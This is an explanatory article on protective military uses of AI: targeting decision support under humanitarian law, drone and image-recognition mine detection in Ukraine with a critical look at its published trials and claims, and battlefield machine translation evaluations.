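# Non-lethal and protective military uses of AI, and human control over lethal decisions

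## What counts as protective use, and who decides to fire

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many tasks, much of it away from weapons. Software predicts when an aircraft part will fail, translates intercepted speech, sorts drone video and picks out objects on the ground that may be mines. Some of it also helps staff officers work out what a possible target is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, has followed this last use closely. According to its *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), such tools are now fully part of armed conflicts, mostly in the planning before any use of force.

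Supporters of protective military AI argue that many civilians die in war because someone mistook them for an enemy, that better software would make that mistake rarer, and that no machine kills anyone on its own as long as a person decides whether to fire. Whether AI can reduce wrongful deaths with a person deciding whether to fire depends largely on how many of those deaths come from mistaken identity.

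Some of the fullest evidence comes from CNA, a US research organisation whose analysts have reviewed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) explains that the US military in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died as bystanders to attacks on real targets. The analysts found that in about half of the incidents, forces had attacked civilians whom they mistook for a valid target. More accurate bombs do not prevent this kind of misidentification. Sometimes troops misread behaviour, as when a driver fails to slow down at a checkpoint because dust hides the soldier's signal. They also sometimes identify a fighter correctly but then lose track, and their surveillance ends up following a civilian car.

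The figure of one half comes from a single war against an enemy without uniforms, and from military records that Lewis and Ilachinski call imperfect. Identification is also only part of the problem. CNA (2024) sorted the failures behind its cases into four types: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian surroundings, false assumptions, and commanders who never explored ways to reduce the harm. Image recognition might help with some of these failures, but it can do little about a breakdown in the chain of command.

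### Three groups of uses

"Military AI" covers systems too different to judge together. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) examine systems from maintenance planning to drone swarms and argue that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. When the concern is wrongful deaths, these systems are best sorted by what happens when the software is wrong.

Mine detection, translation and casualty care are non-lethal uses because nobody fires a weapon based on the output. Errors can still kill, since a deminer may step on a mine that the software missed, and a medic who trusts a bad ranking of the wounded may treat the wrong patient first. Whether a use is non-lethal also depends on its purpose. Translation is non-lethal when a soldier asks a villager about a well, but the same software can help mark the villager as a suspect if an analyst uses it to look for targets.

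Defensive uses mainly involve intercepting missiles. Ship-mounted guns and vehicle protection systems fire at incoming projectiles, and in some modes the machine picks and engages the target while an operator watches and can cancel. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats an enemy missile as a military target by nature, which makes it far easier to describe to a machine than a person or a lorry. So in some of the most plainly protective systems, no person decides on the individual shot. A mistake can let a missile through or bring down a friendly or civilian aircraft. Air defences can also shoot down friendly aircraft without any automation. On March 2, 2026, during the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters, whose six crew members survived. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18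 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter suspect that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted fighter, was responsible.

When AI helps identify targets, an error can put civilians directly under attack. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the example of software that looks for temporary command posts. If its training data include too little about local religious or cultural customs, it may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity. The error causes harm only if someone believes the report and acts on it, and most of the argument over protective AI is about that person's role.

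### From finding a vehicle to firing at it

Armed forces describe an attack as a cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose weapons, units carry out the attack, and someone assesses the result. In practice, the phases overlap and repeat.

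Take a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher.

1. **Finding.** Someone has to notice it. Image-recognition software can go through drone or satellite pictures and mark every vehicle of roughly the right shape.
2. **Identifying.** The truck could be a launcher or a lorry with pipes on its back. Software can combine the picture with radar, intercepted radio traffic and phone signals, and rank this vehicle against others.
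3. **Checking.** Staff look for civilians nearby, consult the no-strike list (a register of places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces must not attack), estimate the harm and choose a munition. According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025, some states already compute the expected civilian casualties. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertises a chatbot to help choose the munition.
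4. **Approving.** A commander says yes or no.
5. **Firing.** A crew launches the weapon, or in some systems the machine does.

Afterwards software can also help to judge the damage.

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or recommends information for a person making a decision. Its output may describe (this vehicle looks unusual), predict (these troops will move north) or prescribe (attack this one first). Even a description influences the decision, because operators look at what the software highlights and may never see the rest.

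An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. According to the ICRC's paper, its sensors measure something such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, the weapon compares the reading with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated it does not choose the specific target and probably will not know what it will be, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI, and even a landmine fits the definition. A missile that steers itself, or that locks on to a target someone has already picked, is not an autonomous weapon for that reason alone.

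The difference between the two therefore depends on whether the operator or the system launches the weapon, and the same equipment can work either way. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence system, which detects and selects an incoming object but leaves the launch to the operator in manual mode, and launches by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

Small attack drones in Ukraine are harder to classify. Some carry a module that takes over the final approach if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. If the pilot had already chosen the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Wood and colleagues discuss such "last mile" systems as the most constrained form of autonomous weapon, though they grant that many will often not be properly autonomous. The two approaches will therefore produce different counts of autonomous weapons in use.

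Decision-support software can also become, in effect, an autonomous weapon. This can happen when it is connected to fire control, and Blanchard and Bruun point to experimental programmes in which the software cues the weapon automatically for the operator. It can also happen when recommendations arrive faster than anyone can examine them, and the operator starts to approve whatever comes up. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and could have been checked, makes this more likely. The ICRC calls a person in that position a "human rubber stamp". Human control requires that the person be able to understand an attack and approve, refuse or stop it, not just formally sign off on it.

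### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, sets three main rules for attacks.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, brings a definite military advantage. Tanks and warships generally qualify. A civilian vehicle borrowed by an army to take soldiers to the front qualifies only while it is carrying them. People are harder to classify than objects. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as the act lasts. The two could look identical on video. Similarly, a sensor might not distinguish a soldier putting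 down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires that a person be presumed a civilian in cases of doubt. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced similar guidance that forces must presume people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A software flag is information of a sort, and how much weight it should get depends on how often such flags are right.

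*Precautions are* the steps an attacker must take beforehand. Quéguiner's legal commentary takes them from Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians and obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. A paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, IIHL (2021), lists seven such duties, including care in the choice of weapon. Supporters of AI have their best legal argument here, because if a unit has a tool that can reveal civilians the crew would have missed, using it starts to look like part of what is feasible. Lewis and Ilachinski criticize the debate on military AI for dwelling on the ban on attacking civilians and neglecting this positive duty to protect them.

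*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to judge this in advance and include foreseeable knock-on effects, such as a hospital losing power. Software can estimate casualties, but it cannot settle how many would be too many for a given bridge, because the law contains no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

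All these duties fall on people. Article 57 places them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the US directive on autonomy in weapons, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, puts the burden on the persons who authorise, direct or operate the weapons. The ICRC gives three practical reasons for this. States and armed groups can obey the law only through what individuals do, the judgments depend on circumstances that may change between programming a machine and the strike, and someone has to answer for the result.

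Lawyers and states disagree about how far that reasoning goes. Some lawyers hold that the rules require an attack to be lawful but leave open whether a human or a machine picks the target, and states have not agreed on the point. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out the case of critics who think the technical character of autonomous weapons prevents them from ever satisfying that principle, however careful the commander. The ICRC is urging states to start negotiating a treaty. Decision support raises a narrower difficulty because a person still makes the legal judgment. As Blanchard and Bruun note, the law lets that person rely on automated tools within limits, but nobody has fixed those limits.

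### How often a flag is right

A system that looks for targets or mines can miss a real one (a *missed detection*) or flag a harmless object or a civilian (a *false alarm*). Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are right, and this can be low even for good software.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are moving through an area and 20 of them are launchers. The software flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of everything else.

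| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Precision = 18 ÷ (18 + 49) = 18 ÷ 67, or about 27%.

Nearly three in four flags point at the wrong vehicle. Yet the software has sorted 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%. Software that never flagged anything would score 98%. Because ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers 49 to 1, even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than right ones. With 200 launchers among the 1,000 vehicles, the same software would produce 180 right flags and 40 wrong ones, a precision of 82%. A test on a range full of military vehicles is therefore a poor guide to the software's precision in a city with few fighters and many civilians.

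Engineers can make the software more cautious. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave about ten wrong flags and, if the software still found 18 launchers, raise precision to about 65%. But it would usually find fewer, because a stricter setting also rejects some real launchers. The right setting depends on the use. A false alarm in an air strike can kill civilians. In mine clearance it means time spent digging up a tin can, so a team will accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss.

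If the person reviewing the 67 flags rejects every wrong one, the 49 errors only waste time. If the reviewer approves them all, 49 ordinary vehicles come under attack. A reviewer who catches four in five of the wrong flags and keeps all the right ones still lets through about ten errors, so more than a third of the attacks hit the wrong vehicle. A reviewer who only looks again at the same blurred picture may not catch even that many. A useful check needs other information or more time.

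Greater precision does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. For example, a military staff might attack ten vehicles a week and hit three civilian ones by mistake. If software lets it attack 100 a week with ten such mistakes, its error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but it hits more than three times as many civilian vehicles. Blanchard and Bruun raise the concern that speed can expose civilians to more attacks in a short period, and to attacks before anyone has discovered that they are there.

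In its 2025 submission, the ICRC accepts that decision-support tools may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm, provided that forces design and use them appropriately. The tools could gather public information about where civilians are, or help a planner pick the weapon that would do the least damage around the target. The ICRC also suggests building tools for protection from the start, which would track civilian populations and warn troops of their presence, or recognise the emblems that mark protected people and places.

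Developers should use data that represent the place and its civilians, test the software against realistic deception, and let users challenge its output. These conditions are hard to meet in war because opponents hide, deceive and change their habits, so training data can lose their value soon after the fighting starts. Where several systems feed one another, a single error can also spread through the whole plan. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI is more pessimistic than the submission, and says that in practice these technologies often increase the risks to civilians. It gives no figures for this, and the submission gives none for the benefits. The ICRC wants armed forces to ask whether a task should involve such software at all before they consider any of these safeguards. Its clearest example of a task that should not is the command and control of nuclear weapons.

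## Finding mines in Ukraine with drones and image recognition

Ukraine's state demining programme counts more than 132,000 square kilometres of the country, an area about the size of Greece, as still contaminated with mines and other explosives, according to Reuters' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026). Nobody knows how much of this land actually contains explosives. Large parts are suspected mainly because Russian forces once held them, and Mine Action Review's survey of clearance work, *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026), notes that many such areas turn out to hold few or none. It also cites an estimate that releasing all the land would take around 80 years. Demining organisations hope to shorten that by using drones and image recognition to work out where to look first.

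### From suspicion to safe land

The first stage of demining is *non-technical survey*, in which nobody sets foot on the suspect ground. A team interviews residents, checks records of accidents and fighting, and looks for evidence from outside the area, often with a drone. *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, Htut's study for Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), separates direct evidence, such as a visible mine or a crater, from indirect evidence, such as a trench line or a second-hand story. Where there is direct evidence, the team draws a boundary around a "confirmed hazardous area". Where there is only indirect evidence, it marks a "suspected hazardous area", which is usually much larger because the team adds a safety margin. If the team finds no evidence, it can recommend that the authorities cancel the area's listing as hazardous.

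In a *technical survey*, people enter the area and test parts of it with detectors, dogs or machines to find out how far the contamination extends. During *clearance*, they search all the remaining ground, to a depth of 15 centimetres in Ukraine, and remove or destroy any explosives they find. After a quality check, the authorities *release* the land for use.

The first stage takes hours or days, technical survey takes weeks to months, and clearance can take years. A boundary that is too wide can therefore keep a clearance team on empty ground for months. Much of the work is digging up harmless metal. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD, 2025) reports that handheld detectors can give up to 80 false signals for each real one, and that digging out a signal by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes. In the worst case, that is 20 to 40 hours of digging up scrap for every explosive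 item.

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and operators searching for unexploded ones in Ukraine often find none. In 2025 operators cleared 41.4 square kilometres that the authorities had listed as possibly containing unexploded bomblets. According to Mine Action Review, 38.4 square kilometres of this land contained no bomblets, though some of it may have held other explosives.

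Image recognition changes one task in the first stage, examining drone photographs. People still conduct the interviews, enter the suspect ground for technical survey, and clear it.

### From drone flight to map

NPA first flies a drone over the area at a set height in overlapping passes, taking still photographs tagged with their coordinates. Software stitches these into one large picture. NPA staff used to examine it frame by frame and mark every suspicious object by hand. Since December 2023 they have also used two commercial services, one of them SpotlightAI from the US company Safe Pro. Staff upload the photographs, and the services mark whatever resembles a mine, rocket or other munition. A staff member then looks at each mark and labels it confirmed, suspect or removed. The marks go into mapping software, each with its coordinates and a small picture, and help the survey team draw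 the boundary for the deminers.

Htut reports that by October 2025 NPA had run more than a million photographs through SpotlightAI, which yielded about 17,600 confirmed items. That is roughly one for every 57 photographs, and because the photographs overlap, the same mine may appear in several. Most of the time saved is time staff would have spent looking at empty ground.

The HALO Trust, the world's largest mine-clearance charity, is training its own detection software on labelled examples. HALO says its staff label thousands of images by hand, marking features such as trenches and different kinds of anti-tank mine, and trained personnel then check the software's results for missed objects and false alarms. The examples need to look like real minefields, including the scrap metal and other debris that the United Nations Development Programme's *AI for demining* (2025) names as part of the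 difficulty. At a programming competition in Kyiv in July 2025, about 50 participants worked with some 30,000 photographs that HALO and the Ukrainian company UADamage had taken during field operations.

### What each sensor cannot see

An ordinary camera records only the surface. GICHD considers it effective for finding small items on open ground with sparse, low vegetation. Tall grass or a few centimetres of soil will hide the same items completely, and because they then don't appear in the image, better software cannot help much.

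Thermal cameras measure heat. A mine warms up and cools down at a different rate from the soil around it, so it can stand out at certain times of day even when its colour blends in. The contrast is weaker for mines buried deeper and changes with the weather.

A drone can carry a magnetometer low over the ground to measure the small disturbances that metal causes in the magnetic field. The instrument works through soil and leaves and is best at finding large shells and bombs. Small anti-personnel mines and bomblets are much harder to detect, and a plastic mine may contain hardly any metal. The magnetometer also reacts to shell fragments, which are everywhere on a battlefield. Electromagnetic induction, in which the sensor emits its own field and measures the response, is similarly poor at detecting plastic mines.

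Ground-penetrating radar can detect buried objects and objects on the surface under dense vegetation. The Swiss demining foundation FSD has tested such a system in Ukraine. It worked in dry, uniform soil but produced many false alarms, and interpreting the results took considerable knowledge of geophysics.

A small plastic mine under the soil is therefore the hardest case for a drone. GICHD calls combining several sensors only a promising possibility so far, because there are too few test fields where researchers know exactly what is buried. Another approach is to detect the explosive itself. In Angola, HALO tried a magnetic resonance detector that reliably found plastic-cased mines containing the explosive RDX at depths of up to 12 centimetres. The detector is handheld, so someone has to carry it across the minefield.

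### The trials of 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 the United Nations scattered 50 to 100 inert mines and other munitions over a 25-hectare field north of Kyiv. The developers of Safe Pro's software had 72 hours to fly over it and submit their results. One of them recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Ukraine is riddled with land mines, drones and Ai can help* that the field was ten times larger than anything they had attempted. They took more than 15,000 photographs, in which the software correctly identified 72 items in two hours, according to DroneXL (2024). The detection rate would be 72% if the UN had laid 100 items and 96% if it had laid 75.

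Later that year, Scientific American's *Drones and AI Could Locate Land Mines in Ukraine* reported a detection rate of about 90% for the same technology, which by then could recognise 70 types of munition. This figure is now three years old and applied to good conditions, because the software could not detect explosives under soil or plants. Jasper Baur, who led the development, described the method as less comprehensive than searching the ground inch by inch, and wanted it to supplement that work.

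UNDP ran a more demanding test in May 2024, with money from Croatia, France, Malta, the Netherlands and Sweden. Crowther and Shepel describe it in *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine*. Seven organisations took part, four of them Ukrainian. UNDP used real munitions without their explosive and recorded the exact position of each. It laid 27 in a 1.44-hectare field with trenches and varied vegetation, and six in a second, 5.75-hectare field used mainly to measure how often the systems raised false alarms. Each team had two days. Faulty equipment, wind and wartime flight bans kept four of the seven from surveying the second field.

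These are the published detection rates of three teams in the first field. A dash means that Crowther and Shepel give no figure.

| Team and sensors | Metal | Plastic | On the surface | Buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 4: optical cameras only | 57% | 62% | 78% | – |
| Team 7: optical cameras and magnetometer | 71% | about 54% | – | 67% |
| Team 5: optical cameras, magnetometer and electromagnetic scanner | 50% | – | – | 44% |

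The percentages fit a field with 14 metal and 13 plastic items, 18 on the surface and nine buried. Team 7 would then have found six of the nine buried items, and one more find would have raised its rate by 11 points. With numbers this small, the ranking of the teams means little. The difference between sensors is easier to believe because it is what physics predicts. The team with only cameras would have found about two of the nine buried items.

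Even those two may overstate how well the method works. UNDP could lay the munitions only the day before the test, and Crowther and Shepel think that freshly turned earth and dead plants probably made some of the buried ones easier to find. Those traces would be gone after a winter of rain. No team could reliably find buried plastic mines such as the PMN-2, a common anti-personnel type. Old scrap on the test range also distorted the count of false alarms, so the trial showed little about how much needless digging such systems would cause.

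Between them, the teams found every surface item, though no single team found them all. One organisation used object recognition to find the second field's only PFM-1, a small anti-personnel mine, in nearly six hectares of ground. Infrared cameras seemed to raise the detection rate of the teams that had them. Crowther and Shepel expect further gains to come mainly from combining sensors and processing the data better, with human experts still making the final review.

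### The study behind the "800+%"

On November 4, 2025, Safe Pro and NPA announced the first results of an 18-month field study. Safe Pro Group's *Safe Pro's Artificial Intelligence Delivers 800+% Productivity Surge in Ukraine Demining Surveys* (2025), whose headline called the research independent, reported that survey teams with SpotlightAI identified 850% more confirmed hazardous area per hour, surveyed 300% faster and cut labour costs per hectare by about half.

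NPA conducted the study, and the author, Kyaw Lin Htut, is its senior adviser for innovation. NPA is also a customer of Safe Pro. The company supplied the data on how much NPA had used its software, and its co-founder, Baur, presented the preliminary findings with Htut, so calling the study "independent" overstates its separation from the company. The study names no funder. Norway supports NPA's demining in Ukraine, as Norad's *Protecting Civilians* describes, but that does not show who paid for this research.

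The full study has since appeared, with much smaller numbers. In the first of its two parts, Htut compared NPA's survey results with its use of SpotlightAI between November 2023 and February 2025. Over one year of that period, teams used the software at 13.4% of sites, and those uses covered 76.4% of the hazardous area that NPA confirmed. This could mean that the software finds more mines, or that teams sent drones where they already expected them. Some land was counted twice because clearance teams flew over areas that survey teams had already mapped, and in one month the software's total was larger than NPA's own. NPA had not recorded working hours in this period, so this part of the study could not measure productivity per hour.

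The hourly figures come from a trial between August 1 and September 8, 2025, in which two teams flew drones over different villages in the same region. One team used SpotlightAI and the other examined the photographs by eye, so the trial tested only what the software added. The villages covered 189 hectares in total, close to the "approximately 200" in the press release.

| | Without SpotlightAI | With SpotlightAI |
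|---|---|---|
| Person-hours worked | 323.5 | 326 |
| of which flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| of which analysing the images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Villages or sites | 11 | 4 |
| Total area of the sites | 109 ha | 80 ha |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Size of those areas | 1.87 ha | 3.91 ha |
| Hazardous area per person-hour | 57.66 m² | 119.85 m² |

The team with the software confirmed 108% more hazardous area per hour than the team without it, far below the announced gain of 850%. Htut found no gain in speed, because both teams needed about 160 person-hours for each hazardous area. The claim that the software halves costs holds only per hectare of hazardous land found, which took 173 person-hours without the software and 83 with it. Per hectare of village surveyed, the team with the software used more labour, about four person-hours compared with three.

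Even the doubling may be luck. Each team found two hazardous areas, and their size depended mainly on where soldiers had laid mines. If the teams had swapped villages, the result might have been the reverse. The strongest sign of a real benefit is the time spent analysing pictures. The team with SpotlightAI flew for twice as long as the other team but needed almost the same time for analysis, so it spent about half as long on analysis per hour of flying. The software is supposed to speed up this work. Two teams are too few to be sure, and Htut calls for larger samples.

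Htut measured accuracy indirectly, by dividing the confirmed hazardous area by the total area of the villages. This gave 4.88% with the software and 1.71% without, and Htut concluded that the survey with the software was 2.85 times more accurate. By this measure, a team that draws its boundaries too wide looks more accurate, although Htut explains that good surveying makes them tighter. Nobody checked the maps against what deminers later found in the ground, so the trial does not provide the figures that matter for safety, the rates of missed mines and false alarms.

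### HALO and the Ukrainian authorities in 2026

HALO had around 1,400 staff in Ukraine in 2025 and uses image recognition in the same supporting role. Its head of research, Matt Abercrombie, told HALO Trust in March 2026 that the software recognises mines in drone pictures in a fraction of the time a person would need. Geo Week News (2026) reports that HALO's staff then remove the mines by hand or with remote-controlled machines, and that mapping software shows which danger zones are close to schools and hospitals. In April, Reuters put the accuracy of HALO's system at around 70%. It's not clear whether this is the share of mines that the system detects or the share of its detections that are actually mines.

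The figure is lower than the 90% from 2023, but the two come from different systems tested on different ground, so the difference doesn't show that the technology has got worse. A real minefield after four years of war is a harder test than open ground with the munitions in plain view.

Ukraine's rules give AI no formal role in declaring land safe. Mine Action Review reports that the national standards contain no procedure for validating or accrediting AI systems, which some in the sector complain about, and that a deminer must still verify land by hand or with a machine before the authorities release it. The complaint has some merit, since without a procedure the authorities cannot formally approve even a very good detector. But photographs can also be misused, and some operators have presented false pictures of contamination to claim that an area needed clearing.

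In June 2026 the government held a two-day exercise to test how the new tools work together. Teams had to choose their own technology for surveying two supposedly mined areas. According to the Odessa Journal's *Drones, robots and AI trialed in Ukraine's humanitarian demining exercise* (2026), the organisers also demonstrated how to search a destroyed building without sending anyone inside. A drone with AI mapped the ruin and marked the munitions, and a robot with a mechanical arm removed them. Since December 2025 the authorities have also had a digital platform, GRIT, to help decide which land to clear first. It ranks plots by the benefit and difficulty of clearing them, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's demining just got smarter* (2026) reports that farmland has priority.

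Humanitarian groups cannot use these tools where the mines are densest. Ukraine bars non-governmental operators from working within 20 kilometres of the front, and officials have advised them to stay 30 kilometres away because of attack drones. In October 2026 the authorities also restricted the planning of new humanitarian demining in six regions, according to a notice in the Counter-IED Report, a trade publication. The army and the emergency services are responsible for clearance near the front.

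### Why a good detector cannot declare a field safe

Suppose a field contains 100 mines and the software finds 90% of them. Deminers remove the 90 mines marked on their map, but ten unmarked mines remain, and a farmer who ploughs the field may well hit one. At a detection rate of 70%, 30 mines would remain.

In practice the software would miss more mines, because a rate like 90% applies only to mines the camera can see. If 40 of the 100 are under soil or bushes, the software finds 90% of the other 60, which is 54, and misses 46.

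A human reviewer who looks only at the software's marks can delete a tin can from the map but can't add a mine that the software missed. A second flight tends to miss the same mines as the first, because a mine under a bush is still under the bush the next day. If each flight missed one mine in ten purely by chance, two flights together would miss only one in a hundred. Using a different sensor, or the same camera in winter when the leaves are gone, would help more than repeating the same flight.

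Marks on the map are thus good evidence that an area is dangerous, but their absence is only weak evidence of safety. Survey teams can draw a boundary around the marks, start clearing where they are densest, and warn people away years before any deminer arrives. HALO's chief executive, James Cowan, told Computer Weekly that this early warning is a main reason for mapping danger areas quickly.

Much of the potential saving, however, lies in the second kind. Clearance teams spend much of their time on land without mines, and they can skip that land only if someone is confident that nothing is there. In 2025, survey teams in Ukraine cancelled 98.4 square kilometres of land listed for possible cluster munitions. The year before, they had cancelled only seven square kilometres for explosives of all kinds. The government credits new rules on releasing land, and operators say that officials have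 become more willing to take land off the list when, for example, farmers are already working it. Drone pictures may have helped in some of these decisions, but the rise is not evidence that image recognition can show that land is free of mines.

### The same detectors in an attack

Armies also need to find mines, often so they can attack. Troops advancing through a minefield need a lane wide enough for their vehicles, and a map of the mines shows them where to open one. In 2025, Ukraine's armed forces had 16 mine-detection dogs for technical survey and for clearing "routes and positions", while the State Emergency Service had six for humanitarian work. A dog does the same thing in both jobs, and so does a drone with image recognition. The tool can fairly be called non-lethal, but it may be used to support an assault in which many people die.

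Safe Pro Group sells to both military and humanitarian customers. In April 2025 it advertised a version of SpotlightAI for "Military Force Protection and Humanitarian Applications". That September, the drone maker Red Cat announced that it would build Safe Pro's threat detection into its Black Widow military drone. Safe Pro has since adapted its software for US Army exercises in which drones fly without satellite navigation.

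The limits that rule the software out for releasing farmland matter less in military operations. A commander needs one passable lane, perhaps within the hour, and may accept losing a vehicle to a mine that the drone missed. A humanitarian deminer has to find every mine, because farmers and their children will use the whole field for decades.

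## Machine translation for soldiers and for intelligence

Soldiers use translation software to talk to people face to face, for example at a checkpoint or in a clinic. Intelligence analysts use it to go through phone calls and messages between people who don't know they are being monitored. The software may be the same, but only the people talking with a soldier can say that they haven't understood.

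Armies want these tools because linguists are scarce. Rahimi (2026), in *The False Hope Of AI For Warzone Language Needs*, notes that in 2016 fewer than 500 people in the British armed forces had professional working proficiency in a foreign language. In 2023 only three of eight active-duty US Army special operations formations met their language target. Armies often hire local interpreters instead, but Divergent Options' *An Assessment of Human-Technological Teaming Solutions for Intelligence Collection Purposes* (2026) warns that an unvetted interpreter can use an intelligence report to settle a tribal or business dispute.

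### How an error passes down the chain

A typical speech translator is a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, a translation engine translates the text, and a synthesiser reads the translation aloud. *Technically Speaking* (Doney, Bates and Blocker, 2017), a US Army account of its own system, explains that the first two programs each pick the most likely match, based on the examples that developers trained them on. If the recogniser picks the wrong word, the translation engine translates that wrong word.

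*Standardized ILR-Based and Task-Based Speech-to-Speech MT Evaluation* (Jones, Gatewood and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a role-play in which a soldier tries to reassure a frightened Afghan. One attempt came back as "You will not gephardt come with me". The recogniser had probably transcribed "get hurt" as the surname Gephardt, and the translation engine then left it unchanged, as it should with a name.

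Errors from speech recognition and translation also add up. If the recogniser gets 90% of sentences right and the engine correctly translates 90% of those, only 81% of the original sentences are translated correctly. Doney and colleagues expect fewer errors in text than in speech because written messages skip the recognition stage.

### From phrase devices to free conversation

The first translators that US troops carried in Iraq were phrase devices. Speech Technology's *Defense Agency Concludes Field Tests for Auto Translators* reports that they matched English to pre-recorded Arabic phrases and could not translate Arabic into English. A soldier could use one to tell a driver to open the boot, but not to understand the driver's reason for refusing.

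DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the TRANSTAC programme to make free two-way conversation possible, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the tests. *Odds of Successful Transfer of Low-level Concepts* (Sanders, Bronsart and colleagues, 2008) describes how NIST scored five systems for Iraqi Arabic. Evaluators played recorded sentences into each system. A native speaker had listed the words that carried each sentence's meaning, and a panel of bilingual judges marked each word as correct, missing or replaced by something else. The score was the number of correct words divided by the number of errors, so odds of 4.32 mean that about 81% of the listed words (4.32 ÷ 5.32) came through correctly.

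| Median of the five systems | January 2007 | July 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| English to Iraqi Arabic | 1.55 (61%) | 4.32 (81%) |
| Iraqi Arabic to English | 2.46 (71%) | 3.15 (76%) |

By July the systems were better at translating the soldier's questions than the answers. If an answer contained five important words, and errors in each were independent, a system would translate all five correctly about a quarter of the time.

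The score also treats every word as equally important. Sanders and colleagues give the example of "There are now landmines buried under the road", translated with "no" in place of "now", which gets nearly every word right but could get someone killed. The judges therefore also rated whole sentences on a four-point scale. They often disagreed on the exact rating, but systems that scored well on words also scored well on sentences. The evaluators found no clear case of an error like the landmine example in the systems' real output.

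NIST later tested Pashto translators that ran on a smartphone without a network. Mobility Engineering's *Two-Way, Freeform, Speech-to-Speech Translation Systems for Tactical Use* describes 17 scenarios in quiet rooms and eight outdoors, with wind, background noise and a truck used to simulate a vehicle checkpoint. Marines and native speakers of the Kandahari dialect improvised their lines, and bilingual judges scored the conversations from video. All the Pashto speakers had worked as interpreters or as role players in training exercises, so a villager using the device for the first time would probably find it harder.

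### Whether the conversation achieves its purpose

Jones and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured how often English-speaking soldiers and Pashto speakers could get something done together, even if they misunderstood some words. In 220 role-plays, the soldiers had to complete standard Army tasks, such as operating a roadblock or collecting health information from a village doctor. They succeeded in 95% of the role-plays with a human interpreter and 44% with machine translation.

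The success rate with the machine depended heavily on the task. It was 83% for base security, which included roadblocks and responding to an explosion, but between 26% and 50% for checkpoint work, civil affairs and gathering information from villagers. The machine succeeded 67% of the time when the task went smoothly, but only 35% when there was an obstacle, such as a visitor without identification. Interpreters did equally well either way. The comparison makes the interpreters look somewhat better than they were, because the researchers dropped two of the twelve soldier teams and some of the goals for poor results.

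The soldiers could repair some errors. Before sending a sentence, they saw a *back-translation*, the software's own translation of its Pashto into English, and could rephrase if it looked wrong. On average, they produced twice as many translations as they sent. They could also repeat a question, as in one role-play where a soldier asked four times how many trucks a local man could provide and the answers included "Four men and two ways". Repeating the question was slow, but the soldier knew that something had gone wrong.

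Translation software has improved greatly since 2014, so the 44% figure doesn't show how well a current app would perform. The finding that obstacles matter as much as the translator may well hold up better, because handling an unexpected turn in a conversation takes more than vocabulary.

### From MFLTS to language models

The US Army's Machine Foreign Language Translation System (MFLTS) reached its first unit, a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division, in late 2016. It translated speech in Iraqi Arabic and Pashto and text in Modern Standard Arabic, and US forces also used it in Iraq. The U.S. Army (2016) said it did not replace linguists, and suggested that soldiers could use it to check a human interpreter's version. Speech Technology's *Raytheon to Deploy Speech-Based Translation Tools to the U.S. Army* reports a $4 million licence for the software that covered handheld devices and the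 main intelligence systems used by battalions.

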